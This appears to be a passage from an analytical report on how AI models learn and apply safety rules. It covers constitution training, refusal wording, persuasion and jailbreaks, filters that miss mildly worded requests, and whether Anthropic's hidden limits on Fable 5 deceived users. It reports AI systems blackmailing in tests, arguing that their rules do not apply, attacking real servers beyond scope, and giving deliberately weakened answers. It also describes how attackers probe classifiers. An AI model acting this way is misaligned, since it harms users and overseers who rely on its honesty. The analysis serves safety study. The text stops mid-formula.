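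In another experiment, the researchers trained a model on documents about the constitution and stories about well-behaved AI systems, and its blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%. The models that remembered the constitution best also tended to blackmail less, although the researchers had worried that a model might learn to recite it without acting on it. The models' answers about what Claude believes still differed from their answers about what they themselves believe. Claude Opus 4.5, released later, showed the same gap.

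These experiments measure misconduct by a model acting on its own, so they don't show that giving a model reasons makes it better at refusing users. The examples with reasoning were also better written, so it is hard to attribute the improvement to the reasons alone.

Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, isolated the stated reason more cleanly. They wrote three constitutions for gpt-oss-20b, an open OpenAI model, with the same five rules, including one against serious harm:

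- One gave the rules with no reason.
- One told the model to follow the rules because its constitution assigned them.
- One derived the other four rules from support for America. It justified the rule against harm, for example, by saying that America's lead in AI depends on the world's trust.

The original gpt-oss-20b answered 8% of harmful requests written in a certain disguise, and the models trained on a constitution answered fewer. The researchers then tried to undo the refusals by rewarding both the original and these models for answering such requests. Halfway through, the models trained on a constitution answered 60% of new disguised requests, compared with 82% for the original model. By the end, the rates were almost the same.

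The reason for the rule against harm made little difference at any point. Models trained on the three constitutions gave harmful answers at overlapping rates and differed little on tests of honesty and misconduct. A model whose constitution left out the rule resisted for about as long as the others, so the extra resistance didn't come from knowing the rule or the reason for it.

The two teams' results are compatible. Kutasov and colleagues gave a large model many worked examples of moral reasoning and tested whether it would behave well in new situations. Khursheed and colleagues changed the justification in a short list of rules for a small model and tested whether the rules would survive training that rewarded breaking them. Support for America is an odd reason not to help someone cause harm, and a better reason might have worked better. Together, the studies suggest that practice in reasoning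 about a rule helps more than a sentence explaining it.

### What a stated reason adds to a refusal

Developers also have to decide whether the refusals in a model's training examples should include an explanation. The usual refusal is a stock sentence, such as "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that", followed by an explanation. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Refuse without Refusal*, trained four open models on the same 256 harmful requests, paired with refusals that contained only the stock sentence, only the explanation, or both. They then tested the models on harmful requests and on harmless ones that sound dangerous, such as how to blow up a balloon.

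| Refusals in the training examples | Harmless questions answered | Direct harmful requests answered | Harmful answers on four jailbreak tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stock sentence only | 48% and 56% | 2% and 1% | 25% and 27% |
| Stock sentence and reason | 39% and 49% | 2% and 0% | 21% and 16% |
| Reason only | 71% and 75% | 6% and 6% | 20% and 15% |

The first number in each cell is for Llama 3.1 8B and the second is for Mistral 7B. Each of the first two columns of results comes from one of the two tests Kim and Kim used for that purpose.

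Adding a reason to the stock sentence made both models harder to jailbreak, but it also made them refuse more harmless questions. Giving the reason without the stock sentence kept the resistance to jailbreaks and removed many of the false refusals, but the share of direct harmful requests answered rose from at most 2% to 6%.

False refusals seem to come mainly from a fixed opening that the model learns to associate with alarming words. Even "Thank you for asking!" before each explanation caused many false refusals, with Llama answering only 44% of the harmless questions. With fifteen different ways of saying no, it answered 55%. In another test, the researchers used the stock sentence only for training requests that contained a particular word, such as "shoot". The model then became more likely to refuse harmless questions containing that word, while its behaviour on most other questions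 changed little.

Specific explanations also worked better than vague ones. Llama answered 80% of harmless questions when its training explanations named the requested action and its danger, and 66% when they referred only to "such a request".

If the refusal sentence is removed, users may not realise that the model has declined. When asked how to blow up a house, the model trained only on reasons replied that it was illegal and dangerous, and suggested professional help for problems with the home, without mentioning that it was withholding anything. Putting the explicit refusal at the end of the explanation is a reasonable compromise. With this order, Llama answered 60% of harmless questions, compared with 39% when the refusal came first.

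These were small models with little safety training, and large commercial models may no longer depend on stock sentences in the same way. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026), a study of how models phrase refusals, found that 72% of one older model's 144 unexplained refusals were identical. Newer models gave more varied refusals with more reasoning.

### Arguing with a model about its rules

A model that reasons about its rules can also use that reasoning to justify breaking them. Khursheed and colleagues rewarded their models for answering disguised harmful requests. Afterwards, in 92% of their harmful answers, the models trained on a constitution first argued that their rules did not apply. One described a shiv, an improvised knife, as "just a small weapon". The original model made such arguments before only 34% of its harmful answers and often treated the request as an ordinary problem to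 solve. Reminding the models of their constitution did not restore their refusals.

Both kinds of model ended up giving harmful answers at about the same rate, so this result doesn't show that knowing the rules caused the failures. The models trained on a constitution mostly produced a justification first. Those justifications came after training that had rewarded rule-breaking, so they aren't evidence that an ordinary user could persuade a model to break its rules.

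Khursheed and colleagues cite two similar cases outside the laboratory. OpenAI agents attacked the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, although they wrote in their reasoning that the attack was out of scope. A Claude model kept attacking real targets while arguing that the targets were simulated. The researchers suggest that training that rewards breaking the rules could have contributed to both cases.

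*SayDo* (2026), a set of safety tests for models that control robots, tests something closer to ordinary persuasion. If a model declined a hazardous task, an operator pushed back in up to three rounds, first offering reassurance, then claiming authority and accepting responsibility, and finally citing the downsides of stopping. Some models then carried out the task. The setting also mattered. One model refused every chat version of a task but lit a candle every time in a simulator. It could evidently recognise the danger when someone described it, but it still acted in the simulator.

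When a rule has exceptions, users can argue that one applies to them. Companies want their models to help legitimate security professionals, but a model usually can't check whether a user is one. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 was somewhat more likely than Opus 5 to accept claims of authorisation it couldn't verify. If a company checks credentials outside the conversation, as Anthropic does for access to Mythos, the model doesn't have to rely on the user's word alone.

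None of this work compares how two otherwise identical models, one that knows its rules and one that doesn't, respond when a user argues with them. The evidence shows that a model can know a rule and still give in, but not whether knowing the rule makes the model easier or harder to persuade.

A model may also reveal the rules it has learned. Deliberative alignment makes this more likely in one respect, because it trains the model to bring up the policy while reasoning. In OpenAI's published example, o1's reasoning paraphrases parts of an internal policy. Anthropic's password tests suggest that a persistent user could probably learn the gist of any rule the model can state.

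How much this matters depends on whether the rule was secret. Anthropic has nothing to lose if Claude recites its constitution, since Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution* (2026) is free for anyone to copy. A private policy that describes exactly how much detail is too much would be more useful to someone trying to stay just under the limit. (What people can learn from visible blocks is a separate problem, because they can probe a block even if the model tells them nothing.)

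### Knowing that a filter exists

A model that knows its rules might apply them too widely and refuse harmless requests. The work on deliberative alignment and safe completions suggests this is avoidable. Current Claude models rarely do it by themselves. In Anthropic's tests of requests related to its usage policy, user wellbeing and bias, Mythos 5 and Fable 5 very rarely refused harmless requests.

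Fable's users can still run into many blocks. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, describes results from two outside testing firms. Artificial Analysis saw Fable 5 fall back to Opus 4.8 on about 8% of the tasks in its main index, mostly science questions. Vals AI reported refusals on nearly all biology and cybersecurity questions. Teaching Fable its rules better would do little to reduce these blocks, because the classifiers decide when to block.

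*Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail* (2026) measures the trade-off in another system. Without a filter, the model answered 73.2% of harmful requests. Jev, an outside filter that checked requests before they reached the model, reduced this to 2.4%. Refusals of harmless requests rose from 3 to 27 out of 250 (1.2% to 10.8%), and the filter caused most of them.

If a filter stops that much, a model that knows about it might become less careful and leave doubtful requests for the filter to catch. No published experiment seems to have tested this. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 gave undesirable answers to single harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models, but no evidence links this to the model knowing about the classifiers.

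The effect could be serious if it exists, because filters and models often fail on the same requests. *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (2026) reworded harmful requests without changing their intent. The rewordings that made the model more likely to answer also made the filters less likely to detect the requests, though none were designed as attacks. This is probably because both layers react to openly harmful language, so a mildly worded request can get past both.

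Suppose a model answers 2% of harmful requests and a filter misses 10% of those, so 0.2% of harmful requests get through. If the model becomes less strict and answers 10%, and the filter still misses 10% of those, 1% get through. But the additional requests may be the mildly worded ones that the filter handles worst. If it misses 30% of them, the total rises to 2.6% (0.2% plus 30% of the extra 8%), thirteen times the original rate.

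It might be useful for the model to refuse somewhat less often. A model that believes it is the only protection against misuse has a reason to refuse doubtful requests, most of which may come from people with good intentions. With a reliable filter behind it, it could reasonably answer more of them. The developer would have to show that the filter catches the harmful requests among those the model is now willing to answer, which an average detection rate would not establish.

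Fable and Mythos share a base model, which creates another danger. If Anthropic trained Fable to leave difficult biology or cybersecurity requests to its classifiers, Mythos might also become less cautious about those requests, even though it doesn't have those classifiers.

A developer could test for the effect by giving the same model the same harmful and borderline requests under three system prompts. The first would not mention a filter, the second would say that a filter checks every answer, and the third would add that the filter misses some requests and that the model should judge each one for itself. The filter would have to be off during the test so that the researchers could see the model's unfiltered answers. A higher rate of harmful answers under the second prompt than under the first would show that knowing about the filter makes the model less careful. If the rate under the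 third prompt matched the rate under the first, the developer could tell the model about its filter without this effect.

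## Whether silence about a restriction deceives the user

Users know when a model has refused to help them, but they may not realize when it has deliberately weakened an answer. Critics of Fable 5's hidden limits therefore objected to the concealment as well as the loss of access. In Interconnects, Lambert accused Anthropic of "misleading their users". But Fable 5 applied the limits without saying anything about them, so the accusation depends on whether a company can deceive people by staying silent.

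### Lying, deceiving and withholding

Philosophers disagree about how to define lying. The most widely accepted definition, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008), has four conditions. A person lies if they:

- make a statement, in words or other conventional signs
- believe the statement is false
- address it to another person
- intend that person to believe it

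If lying is defined as requiring a statement, lies of omission are not lies. Silence counts as a statement only if people have agreed that it stands for one. In *People v. Meza*, a 1987 California case, a prospective juror was guilty of perjury after the court treated staying silent and not raising a hand in response to questions as answering "no".

Lying also depends on what the speaker believes, not on the facts. Someone who says in good faith that an enemy has weapons of mass destruction isn't lying, even if there are none. A person can also mislead by saying something true, which philosophers call paltering. In one of the encyclopedia's examples, John asks Mary whether she has seen her ex-boyfriend Valentino this week. She truthfully replies that Valentino has had mononucleosis for two weeks, but she had a date with him the night before.

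Deception is broader than lying. Joseph Ellin, quoted in *Joseph Ellin's Definition of Lying*, counts misleading true statements, actions that give a false impression, and deliberate withholding that leads someone to a false conclusion as deception. Ellin adds that people can deceive by accident, but that a deliberate deceiver must want the other person to draw the false conclusion. Withholding information is therefore not enough on its own to be deliberate deception. A receptionist who says that the clinic never discusses other patients withholds information without giving anyone a false belief.

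Some writers define lying and deception differently. The psychologist Paul Ekman counts withholding information with intent to deceive as lying, which makes lying and intentional deception the same thing. Philosophers also dispute whether deceiving someone requires giving them a false belief or whether keeping them from a true one is enough, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy.

The philosophers Bernard Williams and Jennifer Saul reject the common view that misleading someone is morally better than lying to them. Holger Baumann (2015) sets out to answer them in *Gibt es einen moralisch relevanten Unterschied zwischen Lügen und Irreführen?* ("Is there a morally relevant difference between lying and misleading?"). If Williams and Saul are right, a company that uses silence to give users a false belief about a restriction does no better morally than if it had lied to them.

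### From an open refusal to a false denial

A refusal that gives a true and complete reason doesn't deceive the user, but a true reason can still mislead if it is incomplete, which is called paltering. If a company blocked a subject mainly to hold back competitors, and its model mentioned only a real but minor safety concern, the user would be wrong about why the block exists.

A refusal without a reason withholds more, but users still know that they haven't been helped and can look elsewhere. The usual wording, "I can't help with that", is often literally false, because the model could help if its developer had not trained it to decline. The encyclopedia discusses a similar case, in which a servant tells an unwelcome visitor that "Madam is not at home". The servant isn't lying if he means only that the visit is inconvenient and believes the visitor will understand this. Likewise, "I can't"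 is harmless if the user takes it to mean "I won't". But language models do lack many abilities, so a user who asks about an obscure virus and is told "I can't" may conclude that the model knows nothing about it.

When a product switches to a fallback model without telling the user, the user may not notice that anything is missing. How misleading this is depends on what the product has led the user to expect. People can make statements without full sentences by using conventional signs, such as the word "WOMEN" on a restroom door. The model name at the top of a chat window works in much the same way. If a window labelled "Fable 5" shows an answer from Opus 4.8 without a notice, the label is false for that answer.

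A user who picks an automatic setting lets the company choose the model, so a switch doesn't contradict the setting shown on the screen. From October 2025, according to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026), the company's safety routing sent sensitive conversations to GPT-5 Instant whether the user had selected GPT-5 Auto or a particular non-reasoning model. Users who had selected a particular model had more reason to feel deceived than those who had selected GPT-5 Auto.

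If the developer weakens the answer instead, the label stays true, because Fable 5 did write it. But the user wrongly thinks the model is helping as well as it normally would. The user may also be misled about the subject itself, for example if a steering vector made the model overlook a flaw in a chip design.

A speaker who knows a limit exists, denies it, and wants the user to believe the denial is lying in the strict sense. *Lying and Deception* notes that several philosophers argue lying doesn't require an intention to deceive. On their view, a company could not excuse a false denial by saying it never expected anyone to believe it.

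Silence about a restriction can deceive users only when they can't tell that help is missing. Even a curt refusal usually makes this clear, but unannounced fallback and weakened answers hide it.

### The argument that hidden limits deceive

The critics' case can be set out in steps:

1. When a model answers without comment, the user can take it that the model is making its normal effort.
2. The developer knows that users will assume this.
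3. The developer makes the assumption false for some requests and removes any sign of the change.
4. The developer therefore deceives the users who make those requests.

"Normal effort" can't mean the most computing power a company could use, because companies adjust how much they use all the time. On January 10, 2026, OpenAI shortened the time that GPT-5.2 Thinking spent on problems at two of its settings because users preferred faster replies. By mistake, it also shortened the Extended setting, so people who had chosen longer reasoning got less of it until OpenAI restored the setting on February 4. This was a fault in the service, but OpenAI had not reduced anyone's reasoning time because of what they asked.

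The assumption should therefore be narrower, namely that the developer has not made the answer worse because of the question. Nearly everyone who gets an ordinary-looking answer assumes at least this.

Anthropic could hardly deny knowing that users would make this assumption, because its launch post encouraged it. The company promised to tell users whenever a classifier sent their request to Opus 4.8, so a reader would naturally take the absence of a notice to mean that no restriction had acted. Anthropic had given silence a meaning, as in the juror's case. The promise covered only the visible classifiers, so the company technically kept it. But Anthropic had also offered to discuss every new safeguard in the post, and leaving out the hidden limits was misleading at best. Whether it was a lie depends on what the post's writers knew, and they may not have known about those limits.

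A developer can also know that a restriction will mislead users without wanting it to. It could say that it only meant to slow down dangerous research and regretted the effect on users' beliefs. One test of this claim is whether the restriction was designed to work with users knowing about it. OpenAI's rerouting of GPT-5.3-Codex requests passes this test. The company had planned a message to users but started rerouting before the message was ready everywhere, so any deception was probably inadvertent.

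Fable's hidden limits fail this test, given Anthropic's reason for hiding them. The company said that people can probe a visible safeguard. The restriction was supposed to work better because affected users could not tell that it was active, so keeping them unaware was part of the method.

### Anthropic's possible replies

#### The system card disclosed the limits

Anthropic described the hidden limits in a document that anyone could read on launch day. This is its best defense, because a warning can change whether something counts as deception. One definition of lying in the encyclopedia covers only attempts to mislead someone "without forewarning". For example, poker players can't complain about a bluff, because they know the game allows it.

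But the warning appeared only in the long system card, so anyone who relied on the launch post got no warning.

Even a customer who read the card could not tell which answers the limits had affected. Anthropic's estimate that the limits affect 0.03% of traffic might have added to the false impression. A reader who knows only that figure should be 99.97% confident that a given answer is normal, and will be wrong when the answer is an affected one.

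Someone building a pretraining pipeline had good reason to be less confident, and might have ended up unsure whether the answer was normal without believing anything false. Whether Anthropic deceived that person depends on whether keeping someone from the truth counts as deception, which is disputed. General disclosure therefore reduces the number of people deceived, but not to zero.

#### The terms of service already forbade the use

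Anthropic could be justified in refusing a request or closing an account if a user breaks its ban on building competing models, but it doesn't follow that the company may give that user a worse service and present it as the normal one.

The terms forbid using the model to compete, while the safeguards screened for subjects such as pretraining pipelines and chip design. A university group studying how training works might ask the same question as a competitor without building anything that competes.

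Some critics reject the ban itself. *Behold Mythos!*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, compares the ban to Microsoft forbidding developers to use Windows to write programs that compete with Microsoft's. On that view, the terms cannot justify a refusal, even if the model refuses openly.

#### The limits affected very little traffic

A share of 0.03% is 300 requests in every million. The low share is relevant to the total harm, but it doesn't show that Anthropic was honest with the people who made those requests. It may even have made them easier to mislead, because users have less reason to suspect a rarer restriction.

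#### Wrongdoers have no claim to the truth

Most people think it would be right to lie to the Gestapo about where a Jewish person is hiding. The encyclopedia uses this case as an example of a justified lie, but it is still a lie. Someone who defends hidden limits this way accepts that hiding them deceives users and argues that the deception is justified.

The comparison is weak because building a competing language model is usually lawful, even if it breaks a supplier's terms. Also, refusing to answer the Gestapo could give the hidden person away, whereas an AI company can refuse openly and still withhold the help. Deception protects the company more than an open refusal only if hiding the restriction makes it harder to evade, which is a security question.

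The argument fails entirely for people whose requests the classifier flags by mistake, and there could be many of them. Suppose, for illustration, that 1,000 requests in a million come from forbidden projects, and that a classifier catches 90% of these and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest. Then 900 weakened answers go to the people it was built to stop, and 999 go to people who have done nothing wrong. Even an accurate classifier can flag mostly innocent people when forbidden requests are rare.

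Anthropic argued that a hidden safeguard could be narrower than a visible one, which should mean fewer false positives. In the revised card, it admitted that it had put coverage ahead of precision in the visible classifiers to launch Fable sooner. Hiding the restriction might therefore have kept some innocent users from being wrongly restricted.

But each mistake does more harm when it is hidden. A researcher who sees a block loses some time and can try another tool, while one who gets a weakened answer without knowing it may build on it. A hidden restriction that catches a fifth as many innocent users would do less harm overall only if each hidden mistake were less than five times as bad as a visible one. Anthropic published no figures that would allow this comparison.

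The company can't claim that these users had no right to the truth, so it would have to argue that protecting other people justifies misleading them.

### Who deceives when the model does not know

Suppose a steering vector is weakening Fable when a user asks the model whether it is giving its best answer. The experiments on introspection suggest that the model probably won't detect the vector, in which case it may well say yes. That reply would be false, but like the good-faith claim about weapons of mass destruction, it would not be a lie under the standard definition, because the model does not believe it to be false.

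A company that uses a model to create a false impression isn't excused by the model's sincerity. People can lie to each other through things that aren't people, as in the encyclopedia's example of someone who types false answers to a bank's questions into a cash machine. A closer comparison might be a salesperson whose manager has removed any mention of a known fault from the brochure. The manager deceives customers through an honest salesperson, and may do so more effectively because the salesperson believes the brochure.

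This conclusion doesn't depend on whether a model can believe or intend anything, because the people who designed the restriction can do both.

The model's part in the deception depends on how it is restricted. If a steering vector weakens the answer without the model's knowledge, the model plays no part. An added instruction to keep the answer general may not include a reason, so the model might assume that the user wants a short overview. But a model that follows an instruction to pass off a poor answer as a good one takes part in the deception.

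A business that builds a product on someone else's model can also write such an instruction. The business is then the main deceiver, but the AI company shares responsibility if it trained the model to comply.

### Sandbagging on the developer's orders

*Behold Mythos!* reports that Dean Ball called it "shockingly hostile" to weaken the model's help with machine learning research without telling the user. Other critics compared the hidden limits to sandbagging, a behavior safety researchers worry about in which a model hides its abilities from its developers. In this case, the developer was hiding the model's abilities from users.

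From the user's side the comparison is accurate, since the two look alike.

It describes the model less accurately. A steered model may not be trying to do badly, so training it to be more honest might not help. The company can fix the problem itself, as Anthropic did when it changed the policy within days. If a model were sandbagging for its own reasons, its developer might not know there was anything to fix.

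Lambert also worried that a future model might silently manipulate a workplace because it considers the work unsafe, though he made clear that Anthropic had not built such a model. Weakening an answer can overlap with sabotage. A vague answer leaves the user with less information, but an answer containing an error that the unmodified model would have avoided can damage the user's work. Anthropic wrote only that the safeguards would "limit effectiveness", which could describe either.

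### What the companies' written rules allow

#### OpenAI's Model Spec

The Model Spec, OpenAI's document on how its models should behave, defines lying more broadly than most philosophers do (OpenAI, 2025). The October 27, 2025 version includes "lying by omission", which means deliberately withholding information that would materially change the user's understanding of the truth. Under the Spec, a model should also be open by default about its abilities and actions, especially where a reasonable user might be surprised.

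When a model can't give a full answer, it should usually explain why briefly and then offer whatever help is safe. If a user makes a harmful purpose explicit, the model can refuse without doing either.

In one of the spec's examples, a business tells the model to use only metric units, and a user asks how far away the sun is in miles. The model should say that it can't answer in miles and then give the distance in kilometres. OpenAI considers it misleading to give only the kilometres, because that answer doesn't mention the conflict. By that standard, a model that made its help with chip design less useful without saying so would also be misleading its user.

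The exceptions are broad, however. OpenAI, a business or the user can override the honesty rule with an explicit instruction. In another example, a business doesn't want its customers to know that its bot, Fred, runs on GPT-4. When a user asks, the approved reply is that Fred isn't sure. OpenAI warns that businesses that use its models to mislead people may be breaking its usage policies, but it still wants the model to comply.

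For cases where honesty conflicts with a secret, the spec ranks the possible outcomes from best to worst:

1. giving a good answer
2. refusing to answer
3. lying by omission
4. lying by commission, which means saying something false
5. revealing confidential information

OpenAI therefore prefers that the model lie outright rather than reveal a confidential instruction. Its example is a system message that tells the model never to use the word "delve" and marks that instruction as strictly confidential. If a user asks whether the instructions contain that word, the model should refuse to answer, as it would for any other word. The user might then quote the opening words of the instruction and ask whether the model recognises them. If the model refused only when the user had guessed correctly, each refusal would confirm a guess, and the user could reconstruct the whole instruction. So the model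 should reply vaguely that the words could come from many places, and say no if the user insists on a yes or no.

OpenAI presents this as a last resort and expects such cases to be extremely rare in normal use. A model may not lie to protect instructions it merely assumes are confidential. But the exception also covers dangerous knowledge. If a user describes the steps for making a chemical weapon and asks whether the model knows of a use for them, OpenAI wants it to say, falsely, that it isn't aware of one, because an honest refusal would confirm that the recipe works.

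The strictest disclosure rule applies when a government requires OpenAI to leave out information that the spec would otherwise allow. Every affected response must then state what kind of information is missing and why. Users may get no such notice when the restriction comes from a confidential OpenAI instruction. For its own consumer products, such as ChatGPT, OpenAI also promises to be open about the important rules behind its models' behaviour and about significant later changes. This is closer to general disclosure, and OpenAI encourages other businesses to do the same but does not require it.

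In August 2026, OpenAI added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits" to its Model Spec. A model can follow this rule only for limits it knows about. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the spec as a "formal framework for model behavior", but a router that switches models is separate software. ChatGPT could therefore route users to another model without telling them, even if every model followed the spec.

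#### Anthropic's constitution

Under the January 2026 version of Anthropic's constitution, Claude should be open about declining a request but does not have to give its reasons. It should not give a worse answer while pretending otherwise, which Anthropic considers a form of dishonesty. Even if a business has restricted it, Claude should by default tell users what it can't help with so that they can look elsewhere.

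Claude may keep a system prompt confidential and decline to identify the model behind a product, but it should not deny being Claude. This standard is stricter than the one in the Fred example, where the bot's approved reply is to claim not to know.

Fable's hidden limits produced the result this rule is meant to prevent, but Claude did not necessarily break the rule. A model under a steering vector may not know that its answer is worse, and if it doesn't know, it isn't pretending. The rule covers what Claude does, but not what Anthropic does to Claude's answers. Anthropic could close this gap by applying the rule to the whole product, so that no part of the system may weaken an answer and present it as normal.

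### Checking whether a denial is honest

OpenAI acknowledged in its October 2025 Model Spec that its models did not yet fully follow its rule about honesty. Political censorship is a useful test of such a rule because outsiders can check the facts a model may conceal. China heavily censors discussion of the 1989 Tiananmen Square massacre, and the spec includes two unacceptable replies to a question about the square. In the first, the model says the subject is "beyond my current scope" and suggests talking about something else, which makes a refusal look like an inability to answer. In the second, the model describes the square's monuments, parades and place in Chinese history without mentioning the protests. This reply is a palter, meaning that it misleads with true statements. It is more deceptive than the refusal because a reader who had never heard of the massacre would not realise that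 anything was missing.

If a model denies that such an event took place, outsiders have to rule out ignorance before they can call the denial dishonest. They could ask about the event in different wordings and languages, or have the model continue a text that mentions it. One correct answer might be a guess. But if the model repeatedly gave accurate dates and names in some settings and denied the event in others, its weights would have to contain the information, so missing training data could not explain the denials.

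## Whether hiding a restriction makes it more secure

Anthropic hid Fable 5's limits on AI development because people can probe a restriction they can see. Engineers call this security through obscurity, which means protecting a system by hiding how it works from attackers. Park and Park (2026) note in *The False Allure of "Security by Obscurity"* that most security experts distrust it, although it is still intuitively appealing and AI companies have used it to justify keeping their models secret. The experts' objection goes back to a nineteenth-century rule about military ciphers, which only partly fits AI restrictions.

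### Kerckhoffs's principle

In 1883 the Dutch linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs published an article that listed six requirements for a good military cipher. The second is that the system must not require secrecy and should cause no trouble if the enemy steals it.

The rule depends on the difference between a cipher's method and its key. A simple method is to move every letter forward in the alphabet by a set number of places, and the key is that number. If an army's security depends only on the key, it can choose a new one after a theft, but if it relies on a secret method, it has to replace the whole system. *Kerckhoffs’ Principle* (Petitcolas, 2023) gives the modern version, which is that security must lie only in the choice of keys and designers should consider everything else public knowledge.

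Kerckhoffs's third requirement was that correspondents be able to change the key at will. Gantmann and Akhawe point out in *(Re)-introducing La Cryptographie Militaire* that people often forget this requirement. Petitcolas combines the two requirements and advises that any security system should have few secrets and make them easy to replace.

This doesn't require anyone to publish a design. Petitcolas notes on his website that designers need only work as if the method were public. But in a passage quoted by the security blog Shostack + Friends (2005), the computer scientists Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder argued that keeping a design secret is unrealistic once a system is widely distributed. They also wanted many reviewers to be able to examine a design without weakening it.

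Secrecy can still be useful as an extra layer of security. A post from CERIAS, a security research centre at Purdue University, concedes that obscurity "actually works in many cases" but warns vendors not to make it their main protection.

### Existence, boundary and action

A company could keep three facts about a restriction secret: that it exists, exactly what it covers, and whether a particular request triggered it. Kerckhoffs's principle has different implications for each.

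A company shouldn't rely on keeping a restriction's existence secret. Many employees have to know about the restriction to build and maintain it, and once its existence leaks, the company can't replace it with a new secret. Hiding it also gains little, since anyone planning to misuse a model will expect restrictions on weapons and hacking. Anthropic did not rely on this secrecy even for Fable's hidden limits, which it described in the system card.

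**The boundary** determines which requests the restriction applies to. A company can publish it in outline and keep the details private. After restoring access to Fable 5 in July 2026, Anthropic published long lists of what its cybersecurity classifiers should and should not block. The classifiers should block all work on ransomware, for example, and penetration testing, in which a professional attacks a client's systems to find weaknesses. They should allow debugging, installing security patches and analysing malicious software that someone else has written.

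These lists are useful to a security engineer deciding whether to buy Fable. An attacker learns little from them, because anyone could guess that Anthropic blocks ransomware. The exact boundary depends on the classifier's weights and threshold, which Anthropic can change by retraining. This makes the details a better secret than the restriction's existence, although retraining takes weeks rather than the moments needed to change a cipher key.

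**Action** is whether the restriction affected a particular request. Kerckhoffs's principle doesn't settle whether a company may hide this. Defenders should assume that the enemy knows how the system works, but it doesn't follow that they must report the result of each attempt to break it. Fable's hidden limits concealed both the details of the boundary and whether the limits had affected a particular request. Dismissing them as "security through obscurity" is too quick, because Anthropic had a specific argument for concealing the latter.

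### The case for hiding when a restriction acts

When blocks are visible, an attacker can see whether an attempt has failed. This hardly helps someone guessing a good password, because twelve random letters can form about 95 quadrillion passwords and a wrong guess rules out only one. A classifier has no such secret, and it treats similar requests similarly, so an attacker can learn something from one attempt that applies to the next. Published research has found that such feedback helps attackers find jailbreaks.

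A company that makes its blocks visible therefore has to prepare for people who will test where the boundary is. Anthropic's safety margin helps because it keeps a small classifier error from letting a dangerous request through. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the margin also limits the harm from many jailbreaks, because an attacker who gets slightly past the boundary reaches only low-risk material.

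If attackers can't find the edge of a restriction, the company might need a smaller safety margin around it. This is probably what Anthropic meant when it said that visible safeguards "can be probed" and so must be robust, while hidden ones could be "targeted more narrowly", with very few false positives (Willison reproduces the statement). The secrecy would then also benefit honest users, since the restriction would affect fewer of them.

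Hiding a restriction could also delay attackers. They may waste days on a poor answer, when a visible block would have let them switch to another company's model straight away.

Anthropic's scale for rating jailbreaks also treats secrecy as having some value. One of its four measures is how easily an attacker could obtain the technique. A jailbreak that is already public gets the full score on this measure, while one that takes months of specialist work to find, or that a trusted reporter keeps confidential, gets zero.

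However, Anthropic used hidden limits only for AI development. It chose visible blocks for biology, where it has said misuse could be catastrophic. If hiding were plainly safer, biology would have been the obvious place for it. Anthropic may have chosen visible blocks because a weakened answer from Fable might still contain something dangerous, whereas a block or an answer from a weaker model limits the help more predictably. If so, hiding is better suited to restrictions where some leakage is acceptable than to those meant to prevent a disaster.

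### How many tests it takes to detect a hidden restriction

Even without a notice, a determined group can find out that something is weakening a model's answers by giving the model many tasks, scoring the results, and comparing them with those of an unrestricted version.

Suppose the unrestricted version completes 80% of a set of programming tasks and the restricted one completes 60%. The number of trials needed for each version is approximately

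*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²,

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two success rates. The 1.96 limits the chance of reporting a difference that doesn't exist to 5%, and the 0.84 gives the evaluator an 80% chance of detecting a real one. With these figures, *n* is 7.84 × 0.40 / 0.04, or about 78. The evaluator therefore needs about 80 trials per version, 160 in all.

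That number is modest for a company with automatic scoring, but a person who asks one question about a training pipeline can't do anything similar. Well-funded organisations, which may include the ones a hidden restriction was meant to stop, can therefore detect it more easily than students and small research groups can.

The difference could be smaller, which would make the test harder. Telling 80% from 75% takes about 1,090 trials per version. The evaluator also needs access to Mythos, the unrestricted version, which a rival developer is unlikely to have. Without it, a score of 60% might reflect the model's ability rather than a restriction. The rival could still compare Fable with other companies' models and use whichever does best, without knowing why Fable did worse.

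The same arithmetic also supports Anthropic's argument. An attacker who discovers a restriction still has to find requests that escape it. With a visible notice, the attacker learns from one attempt whether a request was restricted. If the restriction is hidden, the attacker might have to score dozens of attempts to judge each new approach. Hiding a restriction can therefore considerably slow down even an attacker who knows about it.

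Hiding Fable's limits plausibly made them more secure, but the size of the benefit is unknown. Anthropic has published no test of how much time hiding them gained, and the hidden version was in service too briefly for outsiders to measure it.

### Errors that nobody reports

A company that hides a restriction loses the reports that would help it correct mistakes. Anthropic's estimate for Fable's hidden limits, 0.03% of traffic or 300 requests per million, doesn't show how many of those requests came from people building frontier models. That depends on the classifier's precision, the share of flagged requests that are actually of the restricted kind. Anthropic did not publish the precision, so the values in this table are illustrative.

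| Precision | Restricted requests among the 300 flagged | Harmless requests among the 300 flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 297 | 3 |
| 90% | 270 | 30 |
| 50% | 150 | 150 |
| 10% | 30 | 270 |

All four rows are consistent with the 0.03% estimate. If "very few false positives" meant a precision of 99%, the restriction would weaken the answers to three harmless requests in a million. At 10%, the total share of traffic affected would be just as small, but the restriction would mostly weaken the work of people it wasn't meant to affect.

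Suppose the precision is 50% and one in ten wrongly blocked users complains when the block is visible. The company then gets 15 complaints per million requests, each about a specific mistake. If the restriction is hidden, the company gets no complaints, or only vague ones that the model seems worse than usual.

The company could look for mistakes itself, since reviewing 300 flagged requests per million is feasible, at least for a sample of the traffic. But a reviewer sees only the conversation and may not be able to tell a university project from a commercial one. Reviewers would also probably apply the same written rules as the classifier, so they could miss a mistake in the rules. Affected users know what they were trying to do and have a strong incentive to complain.

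#### Who finds the flaws first

A restriction can also fail by letting dangerous requests through. Park and Park used game theory, the mathematics of how people choose when their results depend on each other's choices, to ask who finds a system's flaws first. In their model, hackers decide which system to examine. Good hackers report the flaws they find, and bad ones exploit or sell them. A hacker's chance of being first is

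*p*ᵢ = *w*(*s*ᵢ) / Σⱼ *w*(*s*ⱼ),

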